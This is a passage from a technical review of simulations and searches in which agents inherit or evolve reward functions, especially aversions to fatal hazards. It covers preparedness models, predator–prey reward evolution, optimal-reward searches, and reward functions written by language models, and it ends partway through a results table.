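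Feedback can also evolve without a separate evaluation network. In *Machine Learned Learning Machines*, Sheneman and Hintze (2017) evolved networks of logic gates in which some gates change their behaviour in response to signals generated by the network itself. Each agent had to find its way to a goal on a walled grid, but its four controls were randomly assigned to four actions at birth, giving 24 possible arrangements. It received no outside signal about whether it was doing well. After 500,000 generations, agents in 225 of 300 runs could reach the goal, compared with 75 of 300 when the networks had only fixed, deterministic gates.

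Sheneman and Hintze then stopped the adjustable gates from changing and tested the same agents again. Performance dropped sharply, so the agents had been relying on learning rather than inborn behaviour. The same test would help separate inherited avoidance from learned avoidance in a world with carnivores. Their task provides no evidence about danger, because wrong moves wasted time and nothing threatened the agents.

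### Evolved shaping rewards in robots

In *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) studied inherited rewards in the Cyber Rodent, a small mobile robot. In embodied evolution, robots select and reproduce among themselves, without a central program that ranks them. Because a laboratory has only a few robots, Elfwing and colleagues let each one host a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. They ran most of the evolution in simulation, then transferred the results to real robots.

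The agents learned basic behaviours, such as recharging their batteries and mating, by reinforcement learning. Evolution adjusted settings such as the learning rate, along with extra rewards that guided the learning. In part of the work, these extra rewards were potential-based shaping rewards, and evolving them together with the settings helped agents find a first solution sooner and reach reliable behaviour faster.

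This is good evidence that an outer search can find rewards that help a limited learner, but it provides little support for inherited aversion. An agent that fails to recharge runs out of energy, but it prevents this by going to the battery, so the task resembles foraging. Potential-based shaping also couldn't create a lasting fear by itself, because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Rewards that parents revise

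In all these designs, offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, drops that restriction. Simulated creatures called Ents live in a three-dimensional world with gravity, collisions and a single external source of energy. They eat plants, other Ents and processed food, and they can die of starvation, impact or predation. An Ent's reward is a sum of several components, each with its own coefficient. It inherits from its mother both the coefficients and an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. It revises both from experience and passes the revised versions to its offspring.

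Bailey tested whether a population of simulated agents, called Ents, could change its rewards when they encouraged harmful behaviour. The Ents abandoned one such behaviour, increased a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new items that Bailey placed in their world. Bailey gave them no explicit goal of survival and did not score them with an external fitness function.

The Ents therefore passed on a changed attitude towards something harmful, which goes beyond foraging, but parents could survive the harm. If a forager falls ill after eating a berry, a scheme like Bailey's can give its young a lower coefficient for that berry. When the harm is survivable, revision by parents is likely to be much faster than selection, because one lifetime's experience can directly change the next generation's rewards. If the first encounter is fatal, the lineage still depends on selection among existing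 coefficients.

The Ents also learn their behaviour collectively, so one Ent's experience can affect how others act. A newborn Ent that avoids a hazard may draw on what other Ents learned, including some that have since died, and not only on the reward it inherited.

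## Simulated populations in which a wrong choice can kill

In the 2026 version of Ackley and Littman's world, an agent in full health could survive nine attacks, so it could learn from its injuries. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated a simpler world in which a bad choice either kills an agent at once or does it no harm.

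Agents choose among ten options, which could stand for foods or places. Each option gives a reward between 0 and 20, and up to seven are fatal, meaning an agent that chooses one dies with probability 0.5. An agent that survives receives the reward as usual, with no sign that the choice could have killed it. In the main runs, the same options stay fatal throughout.

At each step, each of the 100 agents chooses an option, and a wrong choice can kill it. Other causes kill 2% of the agents, and the survivors' offspring replace the dead. Agents that have collected more reward in their lives are more likely to become parents. In a harmless world, an agent lives 50 steps on average, so a run of 50,000 steps covers about 1,000 lifetimes.

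### One choice with numbers

Every agent keeps a learned value Q for each option, which starts at 10, the average reward. When it chooses option i, survives and receives reward R, it updates that value:

Qᵢ ← Qᵢ + 0.3 (R − Qᵢ)

It also inherits ten *preparedness* values, P₁ to P₁₀, which stay fixed for life. These are all zero in the founders, and a mutation can move one of them by up to 20 in either direction. The agent's chance of choosing option i is

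Pr(i) = e^(Qᵢ + Pᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Qⱼ + Pⱼ)

Suppose one of the ten options is fatal and gives a reward of 20. A newborn without preparedness values all ten equally, so it has a 10% chance of picking the fatal option and a 5% chance of dying. If it picks that option and survives, the learned value rises to 10 + 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 13. Its chance of picking the same option again is then e¹³/(e¹³ + 9e¹⁰), or about 69%, and its risk of dying on the next step is about 35%. Its only experience of the option was good, as with the risky option in the earlier two-option illustration.

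With an inherited preparedness of −5 for that option, the newborn would pick it less than once in 1,000 choices. After surviving it once, the agent would pick it again only 1.5% of the time. Surviving it a second time would raise the learned value to 15.1, enough to cancel the −5. A preparedness of −10 would be more reliable, because the learned value can't exceed 20, so the total could never exceed that of an untried option.

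Preparedness looks like a bias added at the last moment, but it has the same effect as an inherited reward combined with an inherited starting value. If we write V for Q + P, the update becomes

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + 0.3 (R + Pᵢ − Vᵢ)

with V starting at 10 + P. An agent that learns only from its own choices therefore behaves exactly as if it had been born with a lower value for the option and also received a penalty every time it chose it. This is the combination that protected the learner best in the two-option illustration.

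### Attraction to safety and aversion to danger

Preparedness evolved reliably, and populations that could evolve it had far fewer deaths from fatal options than populations that could not. As the number of fatal options rose, the highest of an agent's ten preparedness values rose almost in proportion, while the lowest stayed about the same, so the inherited values were not mainly aversions.

The choice formula shows why attraction is so effective in a very dangerous world. The table gives a newborn's chance of dying on its first choice, calculated from the formula.

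| Inherited preparedness | One fatal option | Seven fatal options |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 35% |
| −5 for one fatal option | 0.04% | 33% |
| +5 for one safe option | 0.3% | 2% |

When only one option is fatal, a single mutation that makes the agent dislike it almost eliminates the risk. When seven are fatal, disliking one of them hardly helps, because the agent usually picks another of the seven. A single mutation that attracts the agent to a safe option protects it from all seven. Seven separate aversions would lower the risk further, to 0.8%, but they would have to evolve one by one.

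Because the formula depends only on differences between options, raising the three safe options by 5 has the same effect as lowering the seven fatal ones by 5. An observer who saw an agent consistently avoid the fatal options could not tell whether it had inherited a fear of them or a liking for the safe ones. Similarly, foragers on the plateau might stay away from the cliff because they are born liking bushes that grow inland, rather than because they fear the cliff.

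The lowest preparedness value was also negative in worlds with no fatal options. Lindström and colleagues attribute this to a process like genetic drift, since an unnecessary aversion affected foraging only slightly, and learning reduced that effect further. If ten values drift at random, the lowest will usually be negative, so a negative average for the lowest value doesn't show that agents disliked the fatal options in particular. The fall in deaths is better evidence that selection had shaped the agents' choices. A direct test would compare the average preparedness for fatal options with that for safe ones.

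The danger in these worlds is also very common. One fatal option kills one newborn in 20 on its first choice, so selection can act on it even in a population of 100. The result is weak evidence about hazards that kill one individual in 1,000.

### Safety at the expense of foraging

Averaged over the worlds, agents in populations with preparedness died less often but collected less reward. An agent with a strong innate liking for a safe option may never find a better one. Suppose it has a preparedness of +10 for a safe option that gives a reward of 8, while another safe option gives 18. Once it has learned the first option's reward, it will pick something else only about 0.3% of the time. In 50 steps it has a 14% chance of trying any other option, let alone the best one. This lack of exploration does more harm when rewards change, because the option the agent innately prefers may have suited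 its ancestors but now be one of the worst.

Preparedness can spread despite this because selection depends on how well agents reproduce relative to others in their population. A careless agent may forage well for a few steps, but once it dies it can no longer reproduce.

The loss of foraging also depended on how the agents learned. Many agents in these populations had evolved to learn from others as well as from experience. When Lindström and colleagues simulated populations that learned only from their own choices, preparedness generally increased the reward they collected, except in a world with changing rewards and no danger, where it made agents less flexible and gave them protection they didn't need. In dangerous worlds, only preparedness could give these agents a negative value for a fatal option, and they lived long enough to collect more reward despite their narrower diet.

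### What parents can pass on

Some agents in the simulation carry a gene for parental learning, which copies the parent's learned values to its offspring. This doesn't make inherited aversions unnecessary, because a parent has no bad experience of a fatal option to pass on. A parent that never tried the option passes on the starting value of 10, while one that tried it and lived may pass on a more misleading value. For example, a parent that survived a fatal option paying 20 has a learned value of 13 for it, so its offspring are born preferring that option to the ones the parent never tried.

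Parents can still protect their young by passing on a high value for a safe option, which draws the young away from the other options. Parental learning did well in dangerous worlds where rewards stayed the same, especially when preparedness could not evolve.

Another gene lets an agent watch one randomly chosen member of the population at each step. If the agent sees a death, it updates its value for that option as though it had received a reward of −1,000, which lowers the value from 10 to −293. An agent with both genes can see a death and pass on what it learned. Such agents dominated the populations when rewards changed often, and preparedness often reduced their foraging because they had a more precise way to avoid fatal options. Their protection comes from deaths that they or their ancestors witnessed, so it isn't evidence of an innate aversion.

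### When the danger moves

In another set of runs, the fatal option changed with probability 0.001 per step. Agents that both watched others and learned from their parents clearly dominated, and preparedness contributed little.

Selection has little time to respond at this pace. Deaths from other causes lead to about 2,000 births in 1,000 steps, and each birth has a 0.25% chance of mutating the preparedness for any particular option. If one option becomes fatal, about five mutations will affect preparedness for it before the danger moves again, and about half of them will make the option more attractive. A few extra births to replace the agents it kills would not change these numbers much.

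An attraction that evolved when an option was safe can also become dangerous if that option turns fatal. An agent with a preparedness of +5 for such an option will pick it on about 94% of its first choices, with a 47% risk of death. An aversion to an option that is no longer dangerous only makes the agent miss some food.

Lindström and colleagues had to limit these simulations to one fatal option because populations collapsed when there were more. The collapses are hard to interpret. Survivors refill the population at every step, and a 50% risk would almost never kill all 100 agents at once, so a single bad step is unlikely to explain the collapses.

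### An inherited response to a warning

An inherited aversion to an unchanging signal can apply to dangers that change. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) models a young animal that is born finding its species' warning call very unpleasant but is neutral toward predators. When it sees a predator and then hears the call, it learns to dislike the sight of the predator.

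The model keeps two kinds of learned value. The first, w(S), is the value of a stimulus S, such as the sight of a hawk. The second, v(S → B), is the value of responding to S with behaviour B, such as ignoring the hawk. If the next stimulus is S′, both values move a tenth of the way towards the total value of S′:

w(S) ← w(S) + 0.1 [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

v(S → B) ← v(S → B) + 0.1 [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S → B)]

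Here u is the innate value, which learning never changes. It is zero for the hawk and strongly negative for the call.

Suppose the call has an innate value of −20, and the animal hears it after ignoring the first hawk it sees. The value of the hawk and the value of ignoring it both fall from 0 to −2. If the animal's only alternative is to hide, and both responses started with a value of 0, its chance of ignoring the next hawk falls from 50% to 12% under the model's choice rule. After five such warnings, the value of the hawk is about −8. The hawk is now unpleasant in itself, so its continued presence can discourage the animal from ignoring it even when no other animal is there to call.

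In the simulation, the learner met predators alone half the time and with an experienced companion the other half. The companion gave an alarm call in half of those shared encounters. Learners with this help recognised the predator much sooner than those that had to wait for an attack. The same process can attach the negative value of the companion's call to another species' alarm call if the two calls often occur together.

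The genes in this scheme don't need to specify what the predator looks like. An animal can learn to fear a predator that arrived last year within a few encounters, as long as some members of its group already recognise it. Some member must first learn to recognise the predator without this help, perhaps by surviving or seeing an attack. The learner may also come to fear harmless things that are present when it hears the call. Lind and colleagues suggest that genes may direct learning towards features typical of predators, such as movement or a certain size.

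The model's designers set the innate dislike of the call by hand and nothing evolves, so the model doesn't show that selection would produce it. The model also leaves out death, so a learner punished by an attack for ignoring the predator always survives to use what it learned. Lind and colleagues point out that a real animal might die before learning, so the advantage of warnings could be larger than their comparison suggests.

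### Gambles with equal averages

Populations of 100 are small enough for their size to affect how much risk-taking evolves. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) simulates agents that make one life-or-death choice. Each agent inherits a number χ between 0 and 1. With probability χ it receives a payoff of 1/χ, which determines its expected number of offspring. Otherwise it receives nothing and leaves no offspring. An agent with χ = 1 always gets 1, while an agent with χ = 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of getting 10. The average payoff is 1 for every value of χ, so average payoff alone doesn't favor any value.

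In 1,000 runs with populations of 100, the average χ after 950 generations was 0.69, clearly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference. Safer strategies also evolved when 16,384 agents lived in groups of 128, even with heavy migration between groups, because agents competed only within their own group for places in the next generation.

Hintze and colleagues explain the preference with a formula from the geneticist John Gillespie, in which variance reduces effective fitness:

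w(χ) = 1 − (1/χ − 1)/N

For χ = 0.5, the reduction is 1% in a population of 100 and 0.01% in a population of 10,000. The preference for safety also faded when the gamble mattered less, either because agents received a large guaranteed payoff as well or because they repeated the gamble many times in a life, so that good and bad luck averaged out.

Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, found by contrast that population size had little effect on how often a safe strategy took over. Half of their agents received a payoff of 10, and the other half received 5 or 15 with equal probability. The safe strategy took over in 53% to 56% of runs, whether the population was 10 or 1,000. This is consistent with Gillespie's formula, because the advantage of safety and the strength of drift both shrink in proportion to 1/N. Putting the advantage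 into the standard formula for a strategy's chance of taking over gives 56% at every population size.

Mutation probably explains much of the difference. Kolodny and Stern included no mutation, whereas Hintze and colleagues gave 1% of offspring a completely random χ in each generation, which moves the average back towards 0.5. An advantage of about 1% in a population of 100 is large enough to offset this effect, but an advantage of 0.01% in a population of 10,000 is too small.

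This effect is tiny for an ordinary deadly hazard. If a cliff kills a fraction p of careless foragers and gives the others nothing extra, their average fitness falls by p. The variance adds a further loss of only about p/N, where N is the population size, so in a population of 100 it is a hundredth of the main loss. Small populations therefore favor avoiding gambles whose benefits to survivors make up for the deaths, but they add almost nothing to the case for avoiding a cliff.

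The rule for choosing parents can matter far more. When Kolodny and Stern let only the top tenth of agents reproduce, the risky strategy did better, because nearly all the top scorers had taken the risk and received 15. The safe strategy did better when the top three quarters reproduced, and even under a strict cutoff if the high payoff was rare enough. When the risky strategy gave 25 one time in ten and 8.33 otherwise, the safe strategy won nearly every run in which the top fifth reproduced.

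This could be a problem for artificial searches that keep only the best candidates. Suppose half the candidates take a gamble that kills 60% of them and doubles the score of the rest. The gamblers' average score is 20% lower than that of the cautious candidates, but one candidate in five is a surviving gambler. If the top tenth become parents, all the parents will be gamblers. Testing each candidate over many lifetimes would reduce the problem by averaging out its luck.

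*Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism* (2018) reports that rare opportunities to gain anything can also favour caution. Strategies evolve that minimise the risk of getting nothing, even if this lowers the average gain. Agents in that model played a bargaining game so seldom that most died without playing it. Most agents still carried a predisposition to be generous in the game, so selection on the few who play can spread a disposition that most of its carriers never use. MIT Sloan describes a model by Andrew Lo and colleagues in which risk aversion also becomes dominant when the whole population shares the same reproductive risk, as with the flooded nests.

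Selection can favour risk-seeking in some gambles. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (Wu and Pulcu, 2026) simulated 10,000 environments, with 1,000 strategies competing in each. The winners tended to be risk-seeking, meaning they overvalued large rewards, and they won because they picked the better option more consistently. With a smaller set of strategies, overvaluing large rewards helped most when agents' choices were very random, while accurate valuation did better when choices were less random. This fits the argument that a distorted reward can help a limited learner. But no choice in these simulations could kill, so they don't show that selection would favour taking lethal risks.

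### Prey that inherit only their rewards

The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations face a danger that leaves no survivors to learn from it, because a predator that catches a prey animal eats it. The prey inherit no behaviour, only four weights that determine their reward at each step:

r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act m + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred

Here n is the amount of food eaten and m is the effort of moving, as a fraction of the maximum. The last two terms depend on how close the nearest visible fellow prey and the nearest visible predator are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If w_pred is −20, for instance, a predator at a closeness of 0.5 gives a reward of −1 on every step it stays there.

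The reward function has no term for fright or pain. If w_pred is zero, a narrow escape produces the same reward as an uneventful walk, so the prey can't learn from it that predators are bad. Any learned avoidance has to come from an inherited dislike of the sight of predators or be a side effect of the other rewards. This makes the simulation a more direct test of inherited evaluation than the worlds in which agents can also learn from injuries.

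In the standard version, Kanagawa and Doya ran five simulations of about 490 prey generations each. A negative weight for predators became dominant in three of them and a positive one in the other two. In the runs with positive weights, the prey also evolved a strong liking for each other's company. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that safety in groups made individual fear less necessary.

Three runs out of five would be an ordinary result for coin tosses. Mutations in this simulation are also large. If one occurs at every birth, a weight not under selection could easily drift 15 or 20 units from zero in 490 generations, so the sign of a weight in a single run is weak evidence of selection.

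Other results are better evidence that selection favoured fear. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators wider mouths, which made them better hunters, the prey's weights for predators became more negative. In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One lived in larger groups and mostly had positive weights for predators, while the other was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The fearful lineage started smaller but overtook the other towards the end of the run.

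Prey did not always evolve more fear when there were more predators. When food was more plentiful, the predator population grew, yet most prey evolved a positive weight for predators.

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls, which are more like a cliff. Touching one took away 10 units of energy, a serious loss for an animal whose risk of death rises steeply when it has fewer than 20. In all five reported runs, the prey evolved a *positive* weight for the sight of pitfalls, even though many died nearby. Kanagawa and Doya suspect this was because food tended to collect around the pitfalls. If so, the sight of a pitfall would have been a cue for both food and danger, like the sour smell in the two-option illustration.

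Unlike the predators, the pitfalls did not move or multiply, they changed where food could be found, and some agents survived three or four collisions with them. The comparison therefore can't show which difference prevented fear from evolving, or that selection cannot produce a fear of stationary hazards. The reward contains no term for lost energy, so survivors had no better chance to learn from a pitfall than from a predator. If survivability prevented fear from evolving, it did so by weakening selection. Pitfalls that killed at once, in a world where food was equally plentiful everywhere, would be a better model of a cliff.

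## Experiments that search directly for good reward functions

In the simulations by Kanagawa and Doya, reward functions spread through births and deaths. A researcher can instead list candidate reward functions, score each one over many lifetimes and keep the best.

### An aversion to thirst

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for good reward functions in a small world called the hungry-thirsty domain. Walls divide a grid of 36 squares into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and their locations change only between lifetimes. Only eating adds to fitness, by 1 per meal, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

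The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning. Its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues measured the penalty for thirst while the agent was hungry, because it is hungry most of the time. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell on either side.

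The penalty probably helps because drinking immediately increases the agent's reward. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn the value of water from food on the other side of the grid, and Q-learning passes that information back one step at a time.

A penalty that is too large keeps the agent from eating. Some of the other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too little. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) gives the walking distance between two corners of this grid as 5 to 15 steps. Suppose the food is 15 steps from the water, and the agent turns back if it becomes thirsty on the way. It has a 21% chance of reaching the food, where it eats about ten meals before thirst returns. On average, a trip yields about two meals, worth 1.05 in reward, and about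 eight thirsty steps. If the penalty is above about 0.13, the agent gets more reward by staying at the water and never eating. If the food is only five steps away, the penalty has to exceed about 0.7 before staying at the water is better. The same penalty has to serve every arrangement of food and water, like the penalty on the sour smell in the two-option illustration.

This is the clearest small case of a search producing an aversion to something that doesn't directly reduce fitness. Thirst matters only because of what it prevents. But the agent can experience thirst thousands of times without much harm and learn from each time, so the experiment doesn't show that an aversion can protect an agent from something it never experiences.

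### Rewards for opening boxes and for exploring

In a second experiment in the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box normally contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. They tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one for this version made opening a box rewarding in itself. A hungry agent received −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned where the boxes were and how to open them before there was any food, and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as it appeared.

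In a 2010 article that covers the boxes again, Singh and colleagues write that a shaping reward would have helped only if its influence had lasted through the foodless half of life, because that influence eventually fades as agents learn. An aversion to a danger that an animal first meets as an adult would likewise help only if its influence lasted until then. Singh and colleagues also mention that the later events could be harmful instead of meals, but they didn't test this.

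The best reward made agents run back and forth between the boxes, which Singh and colleagues considered better than waiting at one box in most environments. Dabney and Barto disagree, because an open box will probably close before the agent can reach the other one. By a rough count, waiting takes about 12 steps per meal, while going back and forth takes about 10 if the boxes are 5 steps apart and about 17 if they are 15 apart. Neither strategy is best in every environment, so a single reward function has to compromise or let the agent learn which to use.

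The 2010 article also describes an agent that plans its moves with a faulty model of its world. A worm lies at the end of one of three short corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It learns its model from experience, and the model wrongly predicts worms wherever the agent has found them before.

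With the fitness-based reward, the agent usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random. The best reward function raised the average to 408.7 by giving a small weight (0.147) to eating and a large one (0.989) to actions that the agent had not taken recently in the same place. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this agent's choices, so we could equally describe the large weight as an aversion to repetition, which did no direct harm to fitness.

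### Faster ways to search

Testing every candidate reward function soon becomes impractical. Testing each of the 3,240 candidates in the hungry-thirsty world for a single life takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lives and several settings of the learner. In the boxes world, testing each candidate for one 20,000-step life takes more than a billion steps.

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs by mutating and recombining them. Each program calculated a reward from what the agent could sense. When programs in the hungry-thirsty world received the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward function than the exhaustive search had, partly because it could choose values between those on the original list. Adding the agent's position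 made the best reward function slightly better. Niekum also gave the programs up to four random numbers as inputs, and the evolved programs came to ignore them with little delay. This suggests that a search can distinguish relevant cues from irrelevant ones, at least when the relevant ones affect nearly every life.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, improved the reward during a single lifetime instead. Their agent plans a few steps ahead with its current reward function, which a list of numbers θ defines. After each action a, the method makes two updates:

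z ← βz + ∇μ(a) / μ(a)

θ ← θ + α r z

Here μ(a) is the probability that the agent would choose a, and ∇μ(a) measures how that probability would change with each number in θ. The trace z is a fading record of the changes in θ that would have made recent actions more likely. The designer's own reward r is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. When the agent eats a worm, θ moves in the direction recorded in z, so the reward function comes to favour the actions the agent took just before eating.

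Sorg and colleagues tested the method in the corridors, using a worm that the agent could see. As in their earlier foraging simulation, a modified reward helped only agents that couldn't plan all the way to their food. Even agents whose model left out the walls between the corridors eventually did as well as possible, although they took more than ten times as long.

They could do so because their reward function had a separate entry for every combination of situation and action. Sorg and colleagues prove that such a table can produce any policy, however bad the agent's model is. The table is little more than a policy in another form, and there is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Agents that planned three to five steps ahead improved faster with a more compact reward, based on how recently the agent had visited each place. Agents that planned fewer than three steps ahead never reached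 the best performance with this reward.

This method would fail in an environment with a fatal hazard. It maximizes average reward over an unlimited future, and its agents always choose with some randomness, so they will eventually take any fatal action within reach. The long-run average is then zero for every reward function, and none scores better than another. A search for reward functions that produce caution needs to score lifetimes by total reward, so that a longer life counts for more.

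Dabney and Barto's method used the total fitness of a lifetime. At the end of each life, it worked backwards through every learning step to calculate how changing each reward would have affected fitness. In the hungry-thirsty world, it found a reward function nearly as good as the one from the exhaustive search in just over 100 lives, which took minutes of computing instead of hours. In the boxes world, it took 30 lives. The resulting agents ate 13,833 meals in 30 test lives, slightly more than the 13,374 eaten by agents with the exhaustive search's reward function, but they learned very fast in some arrangements of the boxes and failed to learn in others.

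A life with no fitness gives this method no direction in which to change the reward, which Dabney and Barto call an "inescapable drawback". After such a life, they changed the reward at random. If a hazard killed most newborns before their first meal, most steps of the search would be random.

### One object that is always bad

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a neural network as the reward function. It receives the history of the agent's life so far and outputs a reward at each step. Every agent starts with a random policy and learns only from these rewards. The outer search adjusts the reward network's weights so that agents collect more of the task's own reward over their whole lives.

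Tracing the effect of a weight through an agent's entire life would mean working back through thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues work back through only five updates and use a second network to estimate what the agent will collect in the rest of its life, so the goal still covers the whole lifetime.

In a task called Random ABC, the agent moves around a small room with three objects. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. The objects get new values at the start of each lifetime and keep them throughout. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. B is therefore never worth visiting, while A can be the best object in the room or the worst.

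The ranges show why an agent should explore A. One visit to A yields 0.25 less on average than a visit to C. But an agent that has tried both can go to the better one from then on, which gains about 0.15 per episode, or about 7 over the rest of its life. Visiting B has no such benefit because C is always at least as good.

The learned reward reflected this difference. In one example, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The reward encouraged the agent to visit A in the first episode, C in the second, and A again from the third. If the agent tried C first, the reward encouraged it to try A next. The reward discouraged visits to B throughout. Zheng and colleagues' agents came close to a hand-designed strategy that knew in advance to avoid B and try the other two.

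The search had thus built a regularity across lifetimes into the reward as an aversion, while the agent still had to discover whatever varied between lifetimes. Natural selection would have to do something similar with a danger that is the same in every generation. In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward captured the timing of these swaps too, and began to discourage the agent's current habit a few episodes before each one.

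Reaching B, however, reduced the agent's total by at most 0.5 and ended only an episode, so it was not catastrophic. The network also did not protect newborns from their own random moves. If all three objects were equally easy to reach, about a third of newborns would touch B first. If B had been fatal, those agents would have died even with a perfectly trained reward.

Inheriting a policy avoids this problem, and Zheng and colleagues compared this with inheriting a reward. They used RL² to train a policy with a memory, and MAML to train starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. Both did well from the first episodes because their agents already knew how to move around the room. Agents with the learned reward had to learn this from scratch, but eventually nearly matched RL² and outperformed MAML.

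The order changed when Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls, so that the left action moved the agent right and the up action moved it down. The inherited policies did poorly, but new agents trained with the learned reward still did well, because the reward depended on where they went, not on which action took them there. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for Q-learners, although the search had used a different kind of learner.

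An inherited habit of pressing "west" at the sight of a cliff to the east protects a newborn at once, but if the controls were reversed, the habit would send the newborn over the edge. An inherited dislike of the cliff would still be correct, but it would protect only a newborn that lived long enough to learn which control moved it away.

### Discovered learning rules and rewards written by language models

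A search can also change how an agent learns. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a complete learning rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should use its predictions. A rule discovered entirely in toy worlds still worked reasonably well on Atari games. A later rule, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in October 2025. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it can match or surpass human-designed rules on Atari games and two other game benchmarks.

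Later searches use language models. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which language models rewrite the program that defines the learning rule, while the design of the agent's policy network stays the same. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports that evolved algorithms improved on a standard one by a median of 39.8% over 17 simulated control tasks. The gains ranged from under 1% on one walking task to 363-fold on an object-pushing task, where results varied so much between runs that their spread was as large as their average.

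A learning rule determines how an agent responds to reward, but not what it finds rewarding. A dislike of one game's hazards is also of little use in a rule that has to work in dozens of games. Such a rule might make learners more careful in general, but a search over reward functions is more likely to produce an aversion to a specific cue.

Language models now write reward functions too. According to *R²E* (2026), early systems such as Text2Reward relied on templates, examples and human feedback. Eureka then automated the whole cycle, in which a language model writes several reward functions, learners train with them, and the model revises the functions based on the results. *R²E* adds parallel searches with different roles.

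Unlike natural selection, these systems can draw on human writing. If a language model writes a penalty for approaching a cliff edge, the penalty may come from descriptions of falling in its training text rather than from the failures of earlier learners. An experimenter who wanted to test the outer search alone would have to prevent the language model from recognising the hazard, for example by giving it only unlabelled sensor readings.

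### Hazards that end learning

Most of these experiments don't test hazards that can kill the learner. The agent can keep learning after experiencing thirst, an empty box or object B. Losing an Atari game or falling over in a simulated walking task ends only the episode.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, 2025) models death more directly, as a state in a simulated street that ends the task without giving the agent any signal that this was bad. A built-in reward inspired by the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, deterred the agent from such states. But Sanchez designed the reward and its memory system, so the study shows that an artificial fear can work, not that a search would find one.

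Kanagawa and Doya's simulation remains the clearest test of whether an outer search finds an aversion to a hazard that ends learning. In one run that they analysed separately, the prey's average weight for the sight of predators fell suddenly when the prey population crashed. They suggest that predators had eaten many of the less fearful prey.

Their main results also leave out runs in which a population died out. They reported five of the 13 runs with the most plentiful food and five of the seven with pitfalls. The published weights therefore come only from populations that survived, and the missing runs could include populations whose rewards left them badly prepared for the danger.

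### Cost, overfitting and dependence on the learner

Reward search takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs at least one lifetime of learning. Based on the settings Zheng and colleagues list, their search in Random ABC took about 256 million steps, or as many as half a million full lifetimes. A hazard that killed one agent in 1,000 would kill about 500 agents in that many lifetimes, enough for a search to detect it in principle. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations are much slower because hundreds of agents learn at once. They took about 40 hours on a computer with a powerful graphics processor.

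*EvoNav* (2026) tests candidate reward functions for robot navigation in three stages to reduce the computation needed. It first applies simple rules that need no training, then runs quick trials with a lightweight model, and fully trains a robot's policy only with the rewards that remain. If the quick trials in a search like this leave out a rare hazard, a cautious reward will look inefficient, and the search may discard it before the stage in which it would help.

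Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured how well searched rewards work outside the search. The learners had to solve small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gave them four needs, which they could satisfy by seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Each need h starts at 0.5, and the reward is the fall in the total drive

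V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

In the reward function that Metoyer selected from the main search, the need to pick up an object had a weight of 0.632. The first pickup in an episode reduced that need to zero, which gave a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. Later pickups gave no reward because the need never returned.

One search adapted its candidate reward functions to earlier results, and another drew them at random. Including retests, the searches took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, or 3.1 billion steps in total. The best candidate from the adaptive search scored 0.707 during the search, where 1 would mean success throughout training. In fresh runs it scored 0.587. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, which could explain the drop. But luck in selection can't explain why the three best candidates from the random search scored higher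 in fresh runs than before. Metoyer suggests that differences between the sets of runs may also have played a part.

Metoyer then tested the selected rewards on a puzzle that neither search had used:

| Reward added to the task's own | Average success during training | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
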